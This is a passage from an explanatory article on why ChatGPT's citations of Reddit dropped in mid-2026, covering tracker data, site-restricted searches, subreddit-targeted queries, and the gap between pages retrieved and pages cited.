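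The rows do not form one continuous series because each company follows its own set of prompts. A set with many questions about products will probably produce more links to Reddit than one about tax law, so part of the apparent drop between May and July may come from switching trackers. The August comparison is more reliable because Promptwatch made both measurements, but it warned that it could not rule out a problem with its data collection. Over the same period, Promptwatch found smaller declines in Google's AI Overviews (11%) and AI Mode (31%).

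ChatGPT changed how it searches shortly before the August drop. It writes its own search queries before answering, and on 8 August the share of those queries restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, according to Promptwatch data reported by Search Engine Journal. A search restricted to a running magazine's site, for example, cannot return Reddit threads. But Reddit's share did not collapse until six days later, so this change may not be the full explanation. Another possible cause is that Reddit made its pages harder to collect, since an older version of the site began requiring a login in July.

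On 6 August, OpenAI announced an update to make ChatGPT "more reliable with facts and provide more focused answers" for paying users. The announcement gave no reason for citing Reddit less. *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (Willison, 2026) calls it "somewhat vague". Willison, an independent developer, also looked for new instructions about Reddit in ChatGPT's hidden system prompt and found no evidence of any. Klonick and DiResta conclude that nobody outside OpenAI knows why the citations fell.

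ChatGPT still used Reddit for some answers. In late August, *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) described a conversation in which ChatGPT limited a search to one subreddit and to the previous 3,650 days. Fernandez (2026) identifies the subreddit as r/whatnotapp, which is about a shopping app. Of the 71 pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 48 were Reddit threads, and six of its eight citations were to that subreddit. When asked about customer-support software from the same account four days earlier, ChatGPT had retrieved 221 pages, including 84 from Reddit, but cited none of the 84.

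Two conversations from one account can't show how often either thing happens, but they do show that ChatGPT can choose a community by name before it reads any comments. That would let it favor a serious forum over a joke forum on the same subject, though nobody has tested whether it does. The ten-year window calls for caution because advice about an app can go out of date within months.

The second conversation is consistent with a larger dataset. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* reports on an analysis by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, of 1.4 million prompts to an earlier version of ChatGPT. The model cited about half of the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those from a dedicated Reddit source. Citation counts can therefore greatly understate how much forum text the model receives. If an uncited thread influences an answer,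 the user sees no community name or link and cannot check whether the comment was a joke.

Results also depend on the questions and on how people access the model. When Goyal and colleagues sent their advice questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, only 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) were to Reddit. The models tended to cite official sites instead, such as those of health services and tax authorities.

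*Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* points out that fewer citations would not remove Reddit's influence on what a model learned in training. OpenAI has had a data agreement with Reddit since May 2024, which gives it structured, real-time content instead of web pages it would have to flatten. The public announcement doesn't specify how OpenAI divides that data between training and search, or whether its models receive a comment's community and score along with its text.
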